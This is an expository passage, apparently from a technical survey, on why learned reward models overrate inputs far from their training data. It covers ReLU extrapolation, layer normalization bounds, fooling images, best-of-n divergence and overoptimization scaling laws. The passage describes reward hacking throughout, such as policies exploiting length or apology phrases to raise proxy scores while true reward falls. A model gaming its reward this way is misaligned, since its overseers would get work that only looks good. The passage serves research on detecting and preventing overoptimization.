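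In practice, networks' predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training data. Xu and colleagues trained ordinary networks with two or four layers on curved functions, including quadratics, cosines and square roots. They then followed thousands of random directions outward from the edge of the training data, to a distance of ten times the size of the training range, and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each one. In more than 96% of cases, the fit had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 means perfectly straight. This is a fairly demanding standard, since a straight line fitted to $x^2$ between 1 and 11 has an $R^2$ of only about 0.96.

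Rocha and colleagues offer an explanation for this early straightening. They fitted $x^2$ with small ReLU networks of a fixed size and increased the number of training points from 5 to 150. The number of kinks the networks used only rose from 10 to 12, but the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052. The extra data mostly helped the networks put their kinks in better places. Outside the data, there are no training points to determine where a kink should go, so the last slope usually continues.

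The theorem describes inputs far from the origin, the point where all coordinates are zero, but an input can be far from the data and still be near the origin. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied this case, with training data very far from the origin and a new input near it. The same kind of idealized network then follows a quadratic curve instead of a straight line. The score cannot grow without limit this way, because the origin is a finite distance from any given data, but the result shows that a ReLU network is not always linear far from its data.

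### When the straight line is correct

Extrapolating in a straight line is correct if the true reward is also linear. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealized network recovers a linear function everywhere, given enough data, if the training distribution covers every direction from the origin. When they left out some directions, by fixing one coordinate at a constant in all the training examples or keeping some coordinates always positive or always negative, networks often extrapolated badly even though the target was linear.

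Comparisons between replies could easily have such gaps. If raters saw only polite replies, their choices would contain no information about how the reward changes with politeness. The network's score would still have some slope in that direction, but that slope would come from its starting weights and from correlations with other features.

A learned reward can also extrapolate correctly when the true reward has a few kinks. Rocha and colleagues point out that a ReLU network trained on $|x|$ continues it almost perfectly if the training range includes the kink at zero. The network must be able to represent the function, and the data must contain all of its kinks. A network could represent a zigzag with fifty teeth exactly, but if the data cover only three of them, training gives the network no information about the other forty-seven.

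The second condition is harder for a learned reward to meet. Most things people want have diminishing returns or become harmful in excess, so at some point the true reward starts to grow more slowly or fall. If the training data has no examples past that point, the network continues the earlier trend. An optimizer makes this worse by choosing the directions with the highest predicted reward, which are often the ones in which the data showed only improvement.

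### Smooth activations do not prevent the growth

Many modern networks replace the ReLU with a smooth function. Transformers, the networks behind language models, often use the GELU, which multiplies its input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

The GELU function is almost exactly $x$ for large positive inputs $x$ and almost zero for large negative ones, so a GELU network might seem to grow on one side of the data and flatten out on the other.

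Rocha and colleagues showed why it usually doesn't. Hidden units can have input weights of either sign. A unit with a positive weight grows to the right and flattens to the left, while a unit with a negative weight does the opposite. Adding one of each gives

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) + \mathrm{GELU}(-x) = x\,\mathrm{erf}\!\big(x/\sqrt{2}\big)$$

where $\mathrm{erf}$, the error function, approaches 1 on the right and −1 on the left. The sum therefore approaches $|x|$ and grows on both sides.

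A GELU network with 64 hidden units, trained on $x^2$ between −3 and 3, ended up with 34 positive input weights and 30 negative ones. Its slope was 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left, so its output rose in both directions. At $x = 200$ and $x = -200$ it gave about 1,100 and 1,180, where the true value is 40,000. Of 15 such networks with between 4 and 128 hidden units, 14 grew without limit on both sides. In the other one, every input weight had become positive, and the output levelled off at a constant on the left.

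Used as a learned reward, this network would score distant inputs far too low. Reversing the sign of its output gives a network fitted to $-x^2$, a reward that peaks in the middle of the data. That network slopes down on both sides, so optimizing its score would not lead away from the data. The experiment shows that a GELU network has no built-in limit on its output, but whether the score rises or falls still depends on the trend at the edge of the data. In the earlier example, the score grew because the data stopped at the peak, and replacing the ReLUs with GELUs would not remove that cause.

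If a network's activations are bounded on both sides, its score stays finite but can still overshoot far from the data. Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025) proved in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* that a network with one input and tanh or sigmoid units approaches a constant exponentially fast outside its training range. That constant can differ from the values at the edge of the data. When Rocha and colleagues fitted $x^2$ between −3 and 3 with a sigmoid network, it levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the true value at both ends of the range was 9.

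Rocha and colleagues limit their claim of divergence to networks with an unbounded output and no normalization. The output of some other networks drifts back towards a constant.

### Where the maximum lies on a bounded set

In most applications the optimizer can't go to infinity. Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, a drug has a largest permitted dose, and a language model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum reply length. The score then has a highest value, and its piecewise linear structure shows where that value can occur.

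Suppose the allowed set is bounded and has flat sides, such as a box that limits each coordinate. The part of each region inside the allowed set is then also bounded with flat sides. The score is linear on that part, so it reaches its highest value there at a corner. The overall maximum is therefore at one of these corners, which may lie on the edge of the allowed set or at a kink inside it.

The worked example has its maximum at the edge. If $x$ can range from 0 to 10, the score is highest at 10, and if the limit is 50, it is highest at 50. By contrast, $-|x|$ on the range from −1 to 2 has its maximum at the kink at zero. With several coordinates, the maximum can be at an edge in one and at a kink in another. If both coordinates run from −1 to 1, the score $x_1 - |x_2|$ is highest at $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$. If $x_1$ measures length and $x_2$ formality, the highest-scoring replies would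 be as long as possible and moderately formal.

An optimum far from the data is more likely to lie on the edge of the set than inside it. For a single point inside the set to be a maximum, the score must fall in every direction from it. With $n$ coordinates, this requires at least $n + 1$ regions with different slopes to meet at that point. Such kinks can form within the data, where the examples show the reward turning down. Beyond the data, networks tend to straighten out, so a rising score usually keeps rising until it reaches the edge of the set, though a stray kink can end the rise earlier.

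Maximizing the output of a trained ReLU network is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case (*Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, 2018). Practical methods search from region to region instead. *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that finds the best point in the current region, steps slightly past it into the next region, and repeats this until the score stops improving. Finding the best point in a region is a linear program, which computers solve quickly, but large networks have a great many regions.

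Tong and colleagues' own method takes many gradient steps that each require less computation. When progress stalls, it restarts from a slightly altered copy of the best input so far. It can't rely on the gradient shrinking near a maximum, as it would on a smooth surface, because the gradient is constant within each region and changes abruptly at a kink. Tests of these searches show that a search can stop at a local maximum, which may be far below the highest score in the allowed set. The tests used networks with random weights, so they don't establish where the maxima of trained rewards usually lie.

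Limits on the inputs reduce the harm from a far optimum only if the limits are close to the data. In the worked example, an optimizer that may go up to $x = 1.1$ loses 0.01 of true reward compared with the peak. It loses 1 if the limit is 2, and 81 if the limit is 10.

A network can still be overconfident on inputs that stay within their natural limits. Hein and colleagues clipped the pixel values of their scaled-up noise images to the permitted range, which made them valid images again. Each of the four normally trained networks still gave at least 98.7% of these images a confidence above 95%. At a scaling factor of 28, clipping leaves about 96% of the pixel values at full brightness, the upper limit of the range, so most of the image is plain white.

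## What keeps the score bounded far from the data

A ReLU network's score can grow along a ray because the network's internal vectors keep getting longer. Layer normalization, which most large networks use, prevents this by giving those vectors a fixed length. Even without it, scores on unfamiliar inputs often move back towards an average, and limits on a network's inputs or outputs can cap the score. But even when the score is bounded, a search may still find its highest-scoring inputs far from any training example.

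### The ceiling from layer normalization

Layer normalization takes a vector $z$ of $n$ numbers, subtracts their mean $\mu$, and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$\tilde z_j = \frac{z_j - \mu}{\sigma}$$

If every $z_j$ becomes a thousand times larger, so do $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and $\tilde z$ stays the same. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, used this to bound a learned value function, a network that estimates how much reward will follow an action. Suppose the network normalizes its last hidden vector, applies the ReLU, and takes a weighted sum with weights $w$. Then

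$$|\hat r(x)| = |w \cdot \mathrm{relu}(\tilde z)| \le \|w\|\,\|\mathrm{relu}(\tilde z)\| \le \|w\|\,\|\tilde z\|$$

where $\|w\|$ is the length, or norm, of $w$. The first inequality holds because a product of two vectors can't exceed the product of their lengths. The second holds because the ReLU only replaces negative numbers with zero, which can't make a vector longer. Since $\|\tilde z\|$ is the same for every input, the score has a fixed ceiling however far the optimizer goes. Many versions of layer normalization also add a learned shift, which changes the ceiling by a constant.

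Ball and colleagues took $\|\tilde z\|$ to be at most 1, which makes the ceiling $\|w\|$. That fits the version of layer normalization in Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024), *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, which also divides the vector by $\sqrt n$. The usual formula, given above, does not divide by $\sqrt n$. Its outputs have a standard deviation of one, so their squares add up to $n$, the vector has length $\sqrt n$, and the ceiling is $\sqrt n\,\|w\|$.

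The ceiling also depends on how large the weights become in training. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* proved that the outputs of very wide networks trained to convergence stay bounded when averaged over their random starting weights. It also gave an example in which some of the best-fitting networks with layer normalization give arbitrarily high scores away from the data, so the guarantee depends on how the network is trained as well as how well it fits.

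### Reaching the ceiling by direction

The factor $\sqrt n$ makes a large difference in a transformer. As an illustration, take a reward model that normalizes a final vector of 4,096 numbers and multiplies it by $w$, with no ReLU in between. If $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors, the score is

$$\hat r = \sqrt n\,\|w\|\cos\theta = 64\,\|w\|\cos\theta$$

The ceiling is therefore 64 times the weight norm. A vector in a random direction typically scores about one weight norm above or below zero, because the contributions of its coordinates mostly cancel. Its score would exceed five weight norms about once in 3.5 million draws.

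A directed search could do much better by turning the vector modestly. A score equal to the weight norm corresponds to an angle of about 89 degrees between the vector and the weight vector, and a score ten times as high corresponds to about 81 degrees. Turning the vector by those 8 degrees moves it a distance of about 9, while two random vectors of this length are about 90 apart. Layer normalization prevents the optimizer from raising the score by lengthening the vector, but the optimizer can still raise it substantially by changing the vector's direction.

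These figures come from the geometry alone, not from measurements of a real reward model. Trained features don't point in random directions, so ordinary scores may be well above one weight norm. The earlier layers may also be unable to produce a vector that points along $w$, and then no input would reach the ceiling.

### Bounded scores can still be highest at the edge

Ball and colleagues demonstrated the effect using points in a disc of radius 0.5, each labelled with its distance from the centre. They fitted one small ReLU network with layer normalization and one without. Outside the disc, the plain network's predictions kept growing, while the normalized network's stayed bounded.

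*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) repeated this demonstration and found that the normalized network still gave higher scores outside the disc than inside. Both works describe the high scores outside as overestimates, but the labels rise all the way to the edge of the disc, so higher scores beyond it would be correct if the same rule held there. The demonstration shows how layer normalization limits the size of predictions, but not whether it makes them more accurate.

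The 2025 work also measured the size of the highest-scoring actions on four standard datasets of recorded robot and maze behaviour. The recorded actions had an average size of 0.62 to 0.84, where 1 is the largest size allowed. The actions that maximized the learned value averaged 0.95 to 0.99 without layer normalization and 0.94 to 0.99 with it. Layer normalization therefore lowered the limit on the scores but hardly changed the size of the actions that scored highest.

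Layer normalization weakens one process that raises scores far from the data. In *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023) calculated how a small training update at one point, (0.1, 0.2), would change a two-layer ReLU network's predictions elsewhere. Without layer normalization, the prediction at (4, 4) changed about 4.5 times as much as the prediction at the training point. With it, the change was largest at the training point and shrank with distance.

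A bounded prediction can be too low as well as too high. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, small networks with layer normalization learned a sine wave, a straight line and a quadratic. Outside the data their predictions soon levelled off, which is wrong for the straight line. Levelling off did help on proteins larger than any in the training data, where normalized networks explained about 50% of the variation in a measure of protein structure, compared with 31% for the network without normalization. On proteins of sizes seen in training, the figures were about 60% and 58%.

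### Drifting back to the best constant guess

Networks often make cautious predictions on unfamiliar inputs even without layer normalization. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions on such inputs with the best constant guess, the single output that would minimize the training loss if the network had to ignore its input. With squared error, this is the average training label. Across eight datasets of images and text, predictions moved closer to the best constant guess as the inputs became easier to tell apart from the training data. The unfamiliar inputs included blurred faces, sketches of everyday objects and product reviews by new users.

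In one of their experiments, a network learned to estimate the reward for assigning a photograph to each of ten classes, or for declining to answer. The reward was 1 for a correct class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for declining. The average reward for any given class is $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$, so the best constant prediction is −3.5 for each class and 0 for declining. As the researchers added noise to the photographs, the predicted rewards moved towards these averages, and an agent that chose the option with the highest predicted reward declined more often.

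Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how the layers' weights fit the training data. Each weight matrix responds strongly to only a few directions, and the features of ordinary inputs lie mostly along them. The features of a strange input lie more in other directions, so multiplying by the weights shrinks them, and the shrinkage accumulates over the layers. By the last layers, the output depends mostly on the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. When they set the features at a late layer to zero and ran the rest of the network, the output was close to the best constant guess.

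If a network's predictions moved toward the best constant guess on every unfamiliar input, an optimizer would gain nothing by leaving the training data, since some ordinary inputs score above average. Adversarial images of handwritten digits were one of two exceptions. They were less like the training data than the original images, yet the network's predictions on them were further from the best constant guess. Their features were also larger, perhaps because the search for adversarial images had aligned those features with the network's weights.

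In the other exception, which involved no search, a network that estimated people's ages from photographs gave higher ages as the researchers added speckled noise, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. Making an input less like the training data apparently moves the prediction toward the average only if the change doesn't also strengthen a feature the network uses to make predictions. An optimizer searches for changes that do strengthen such features.

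The hypothesis is also harder to apply to reward models trained on comparisons, which these experiments did not test. Their loss depends only on differences between scores, so every constant guess gives the same loss and none is best. Even if the features of a strange reply shrink, we can't predict from the hypothesis whether the remaining constant is below the scores of good replies.

### Why this is compatible with unbounded growth

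The theorem on unbounded growth and the drift towards a constant are compatible because they describe different ways of moving away from the training data. Hein and colleagues multiplied an input by larger and larger numbers, whereas Kang and colleagues made inputs stranger while keeping them roughly ordinary in size. Kang and colleagues' mathematical analysis of the drift also assumes inputs of length at most one.

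Both effects can occur in the same ReLU network. Suppose the network has no biases, so doubling the input doubles the output. If a strange image produces features only a twentieth as strong as those of an ordinary image of the same size, its output is close to zero. Scaling the strange image up 20 times brings its features to ordinary strength, and scaling it up 200 times brings them to ten times the ordinary strength.

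Hein and colleagues also tested how much optimization matters for inputs of ordinary size, using the same four classifiers as in their scaling experiment. They measured average confidence on ordinary test images, on smoothed random noise, and on noise that a search had altered to raise the confidence. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training images | Test images | Noise | Optimized noise |
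|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| House numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

All four networks were less confident on noise than on test images, as expected if their outputs drift towards a constant. The drift was far from complete, because their confidence on noise was still well above the 10% or so that the best constant guess gives each of ten classes. Optimizing the noise then reversed the drift, although the result still looked like noise.

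With layer normalization, scaling up the normalized vector has no effect, so only its direction determines the score. Kang and colleagues saw features shrink similarly in networks with and without layer normalization, so the shrinking doesn't depend on it.

### Limiting the output directly

A developer can also cap the score by passing it through a squashing function, such as the sigmoid $\sigma$, whose output lies between 0 and 1. Squashing never reverses the order of two inputs. If a far input scores 12 and a good reply scores 3, the squashed scores are 0.999994 and 0.95, and picking the highest score still selects the far input.

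Squashing helps more when rare, extreme scores would otherwise dominate an average. The policy in the earlier example scores a million on one reply in ten thousand, and a cap of 1 would cut its gain in average score from about 100 to at most 0.0001. Squashing also flattens the slope at high scores, which slows a gradient search there. At a score of 10, the sigmoid's slope is about 0.00005.

A radial basis network instead makes the score depend on distance from the training examples. It puts a bump at each example $x_i$ and adds the bumps up:

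$$\hat r(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, e^{-\gamma \|x - x_i\|^2}$$

The coefficient $a_i$ sets the height of each bump, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls off. If the nearest example is a distance $d$ away, the absolute value of the score is at most $e^{-\gamma d^2}$ times the sum of the $|a_i|$. With a sum of 100 and $\gamma = 1$, the score at a distance of 3 is within about 0.012 of zero. Hein and colleagues proved a matching result for radial basis classifiers: far from the data, their confidence approaches an equal split between the classes. They called finding neural networks with the same property "a very important open problem".

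Falling back to zero is safe only if zero is a low score. If all the training labels lie between −10 and −1, an input far from the data gets a higher score than the best training example. Developers can avoid this by adding a constant to the labels before fitting, so that good inputs score well above zero.

Using distance to measure familiarity creates a problem that is harder to fix. In 10,000 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of one, two ordinary inputs are typically about 141 units apart. The network's bumps must be wide enough to span that gap, or every new ordinary input would count as unfamiliar. But the centre of the data is only about 100 units from each example, so with bumps that wide it would count as more familiar than a new ordinary input. Using probability density to measure familiarity has the same problem.

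### Fooling images

Limits on the inputs guarantee a highest score, but they usually still allow a vast number of unfamiliar inputs. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels can take about $10^{1888}$ forms, and a 1,000-token reply drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens can take $10^{5000}$. No dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of either set.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched the space of valid images for ones that classifiers would confidently recognize. Their main method was an evolutionary search that used the networks' outputs but not their gradients. It randomly altered images and kept any that scored higher than the previous best for some class. Starting from random pixels, every run took at most 50 generations to find, for each digit, an image that looked like static to people but that a digit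 classifier labeled as that digit with at least 99.99% confidence.

The same search did worse against AlexNet, a larger network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the classes was only 21.6%, though 45 classes had images above 99%. The researchers then evolved small networks that turned each pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns. After 5,000 generations, the median confidence was 88.1%, about the same as for real photographs. The set of valid images was the same in both searches, so the way a search generates candidates greatly affects which overrated inputs it finds.

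Many of the patterns contained recognizable features of the class, such as the red stitching of a baseball on a white background. Some repeated a feature many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the confidence slightly. In those images, more of the feature meant a higher score, even in amounts that real photographs rarely contain. Nguyen and colleagues suggested that such high-scoring images can lie far from the training data because a classifier divides up the whole space of images. The region it assigns to a class may be much larger than the part that real examples occupy, and confidence can be high deep inside that region.

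A second network, trained the same way from a different random start, gave 64% of the patterns the same label as the first. But both networks were at least 99% confident in that label for only 6% of the patterns. The two networks tended to misclassify these patterns the same way, but the most extreme scores depended mostly on details of the network used in the search.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried adding the images they found to the training data as an extra class. After 15 rounds of this on digits, the search still found new images with 99.99% confidence. On photographs, one round reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. However, the retrained network may have learned to detect the style of the patterns rather than the lack of a real object. Of 70 recognizable pictures that people had bred with the same kind of pattern generator, it put 45 in the extra class.

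## Which high-scoring inputs an optimizer reaches

A high-scoring input does harm only if an optimizer can find it. The two searches for images that would fool AlexNet used the same classifier and allowed the same set of images, but one mostly failed and the other mostly succeeded. Whether an optimizer ends at an optimum close to the training data or far from it therefore depends on how it searches, as well as on the shape of the learned reward.

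### When a far slope beats a local flaw

Suppose a flaw next to the starting input adds $A$ to the score, while a slope leading away from the data adds $b$ per unit of distance. A search that can travel a distance $R$ can gain $A$ from the flaw or $bR$ from the slope, so the slope is worth more once

$$R > \frac{A}{b}$$

If $A = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, the crossover is at a distance of 2. A search gains 1 from the flaw whether it can travel 1 unit or 20, while the slope gives it 0.5 at 1 unit and 10 at 20 units.

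A flaw ten times as large would only move the crossover to 20. As long as the slope continues, a search that can go far enough will find higher scores along it than at any flaw of fixed size. But if layer normalization or a limit on the inputs caps the slope's total gain at 0.8, the flaw scores higher at every distance.

The optimizer can often exploit both errors in the same reply. A reply that is far too long and also contains a phrase the reward model overrates gains $A + bR$. At a distance of 20, the phrase accounts for 1 of the 11 points gained.

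A penalty on distance can reverse the choice. If the penalty for moving a distance $d$ is $\lambda d^2$, the slope adds at most $b^2/(4\lambda)$ to the penalized score. In the example, this maximum drops below 1 once $\lambda$ exceeds 1/16, and the optimizer then picks the flaw, which it can reach with almost no penalty. A penalty that keeps the optimizer out of far regions may therefore still let it exploit near ones.

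### Four kinds of search

| Search | Starting point | How it moves | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on inputs | One chosen input | Small steps in the direction that raises the score fastest | Local maxima and the number of steps |
| Best-of-n sampling | Replies from a fixed model | Picks one of n samples | How rarely the model writes an overrated reply |
| Reinforcement learning | The starting policy | Updates that make high-scoring samples more common | What the policy samples, any KL penalty and the length of training |
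| Planning | The current situation | Compares the predicted results of many action sequences | The length of the plans, the accuracy of the predictions and the available actions |

Gradient ascent moves in the direction of steepest increase, so it tends to reach a near flaw before anything far away. If the flaw is a peak with lower scores all around it, the search stops there with a gain of 1, even if it had enough steps left to gain 10 from the slope. A gradient-guided search over text can produce strings that a language model would be very unlikely to write. The highest-scoring string that Kwa and colleagues found this way was so improbable that a chat model would need about $10^{582}$ samples to write it once.

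A planner can accept a lower score now for a higher one later, so a local peak doesn't necessarily stop it. If each action can change the situation by 0.1 units, any plan of more than 20 actions can pass the crossover at 2. The planner can evaluate actions that no policy has tried, but it depends on correct predictions of their effects.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy far from its starting point because each update begins where the last one ended. Suppose a model's replies average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model always scores longer ones higher. The longest of 60,000 samples would have about 410 tokens. A 1,000-token reply is 16 standard deviations above the average, so no feasible number of samples would include one. But if each round of training raises the average by 20 tokens, the average reaches 1,000 tokens after 40 rounds.

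An isolated flaw offers no such intermediate steps. In principle, reinforcement learning can still make it common. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the policy that best balances the score against the penalty is

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

as Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* If $\beta$ is 0.05, a reply that scores 0.7 above all the others becomes about 1.2 million times as common relative to them. A reply that the model used to write once in a million times would then make up more than half of its output. But training can only reinforce the replies that the policy writes. In the first 300,000 samples, there is a 74% chance that a one-in-a-million reply never appears. Reinforcement learning therefore tends to find steady trends more easily than rare flaws.

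The inputs an optimizer reaches also depend on its starting policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* describes an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its actual game score fell sharply. For language models, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that training without a KL penalty often ends in nonsensical text.

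### How far best-of-n sampling goes

The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling has a simple formula. Let $u$ be the fraction of the model's replies that a given reply outscores. For a random reply, $u$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, while for the best of $n$ replies it has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence is therefore

$$\mathrm{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

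This is about 6 nats for 1,000 samples and 10 nats for 60,000. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion samples. The derivation assumes that no two replies tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound in general. For example, a model that always writes the same reply has zero divergence for any $n$.

Even this limited reach can magnify errors that hardly show up in a test of the reward model. Suppose the learned reward is exact except on one reply in 10,000, which it overrates by 1. Its root-mean-square error over replies sampled without selection is only 0.01. But if the overrated reply outscores everything else, best-of-10,000 sampling picks it 63% of the time, so the average error on the selected reply is 0.63.

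Huang and colleagues proved a general version of this. If $\varepsilon$ is the root-mean-square error on the model's ordinary replies, then the true reward lost to errors grows at most in proportion to $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, and in some cases it grows about that fast. In these worst cases, the errors are on replies that the model rarely writes. A larger $n$ makes the samples likelier to include an excellent reply, but also a badly overrated one.

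*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example with five possible replies. One learned reward overrates the two rarest replies, and another overrates the most common one.

| Reply | How often the model writes it | True reward | Learned reward, rare flaw | Learned reward, common flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
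| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Without any selection, the average true reward is 0.31. With the rare flaw, best-of-n sampling raises it to 0.68 at $n = 8$, because the samples often include reply c and seldom include e. By $n = 1{,}000$, the selected reply is nearly always e and the true reward falls to 0.10. With the common flaw, choosing between just two samples lowers the true reward to 0.18, at a divergence of less than 0.2 nats. Keeping a policy close to its starting point does not help much if the starting policy already writes the overrated reply half the time.

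### How the true reward rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Human ratings at every stage would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the true reward. The gold model chose the better reply in each of 100,000 pairs, and they trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these choices. They then optimized against the proxies with best-of-n sampling and with reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

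As optimization continued, the gold score first rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to zero and measured distance as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. They take the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. In the example of reply lengths, shifting the whole distribution by 8 standard deviations costs 32 nats, and shifting it by 16 costs 128. The curves that fitted the gold scores best were

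$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. This $\beta$ is not the penalty strength used earlier. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

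Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and its predictions held when they tested it with up to 60,000. This was a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase suggests, because $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, only grew from about 2.4 to 3.2.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

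Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same amount of optimization, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two. When Gao and colleagues compared them at equal proxy scores, the gold scores were much closer, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Gao and colleagues trained most of their policies without a KL penalty but also tested several penalty strengths. The gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved, however strong the penalty was. Like early stopping, the penalty made the policy stop earlier on the same curve. They cautioned that this result might be sensitive to the training settings.

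### Does leaving the training distribution cause the fall?

Gao and colleagues expected that most of the fall came from the policy leaving the proxy's training distribution. Their example is a proxy that keeps rewarding longer answers after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better.

This explanation is an interpretation of the curves. Gao and colleagues measured gold scores and KL divergence, but they did not check which replies were outside the training distribution or whether the proxy's largest errors were on those replies. They did argue against ordinary noise as the cause, because independent normal noise alone would slow the rise in true reward but never reverse it.

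But a rare flaw can also make the true reward rise and then fall, as in Wahi's five-reply example. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n sampling, when the true reward eventually declines after an initial improvement. So we can't tell from the shape of the curve whether the overrated replies are close to the training data or far from it.

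Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) tested the explanation more directly in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, a small reward model ranked the starting policy's actions accurately but quickly became less accurate as the policy changed. They then refitted the model to the same comparisons, giving more weight to those the current policy was more likely to produce. The refitted model was accurate near the current policy, and training could continue to improve the true reward.

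They also tried this on a summarization task, with a large reward model as the judge. In a single-run comparison, the share of summaries that the judge preferred to the reference summary rose from 59.6% to 71.7%. But their method also measures the KL penalty from the most recent policy instead of the original one, and that change alone, with the old reward model, raised the share to 67.5%. The reweighting was also so mild that a comparison that had become $e^{100}$ times less likely under the current policy still kept about 90% of its weight. The remaining 4.2 points are therefore only weak evidence that the shift in distribution caused the errors.

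Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested whether overrated replies are unfamiliar. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on a language model's ordinary replies, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that a reply was unusual. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 samples when replies were selected by the reward model. Selecting the most familiar reply, without using the reward model's score, gave a peak of 81.3% and a final accuracy of 80.3%. On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with selection by the reward model, but only from 22.9% to 22.1% with selection by familiarity.

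These results support the idea that the overrated replies are far from ordinary ones in the reward model's features, but such replies needn't look strange to a reader. In one example, the reply that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was a readable, wordy, step-by-step solution that gave the wrong answer and lacked the required format. Yu and colleagues suggest that the missing format made it unfamiliar. The language model had written it within 1,000 attempts, so it was hardly in a remote region. Selecting replies by familiarity also gave correct answers more often than selecting by reward did, even at the reward model's peak. Some of the benefit of familiarity may therefore come from favouring well-formatted replies, which has little to do with distance.

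Other evidence is also mixed. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rewards based on written rubrics and found the largest declines on questions outside the training distribution. On one medical benchmark, the true score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the learned reward kept rising to 72%. By contrast, a case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traced overoptimization to a reward model that had learned, during its own training, to give high scores to replies containing apologies. A policy can exploit that flaw by adding a few words.

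A changing policy also doesn't always make a reward model inaccurate. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracked a learned reward over 100 training steps and 25,600 answers, checking each answer against an answer key withheld from the reward model. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. However, the pressure to exploit errors was limited. Training compared answers in groups of eight, and in 57% of the groups the answers were all right or all wrong, which left almost nothing to learn from.

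### Staying close while producing extreme outputs

The interpretation by Gao and colleagues treats distance as a property of the whole policy, but the theorem by Kwa and colleagues concerns policies that stay close on average while producing a few extreme outputs. To state it precisely, let $\bar F(t)$ be the probability that a reply from the starting policy scores above $t$. The scores are heavy-tailed if, for every $s > 0$,

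$$\lim_{t \to \infty} e^{st} \bar F(t) = \infty$$

By the theorem, if the scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any target $M$ and any $\epsilon > 0$, some policy has an average score above $M$ and a KL divergence below $\epsilon$.

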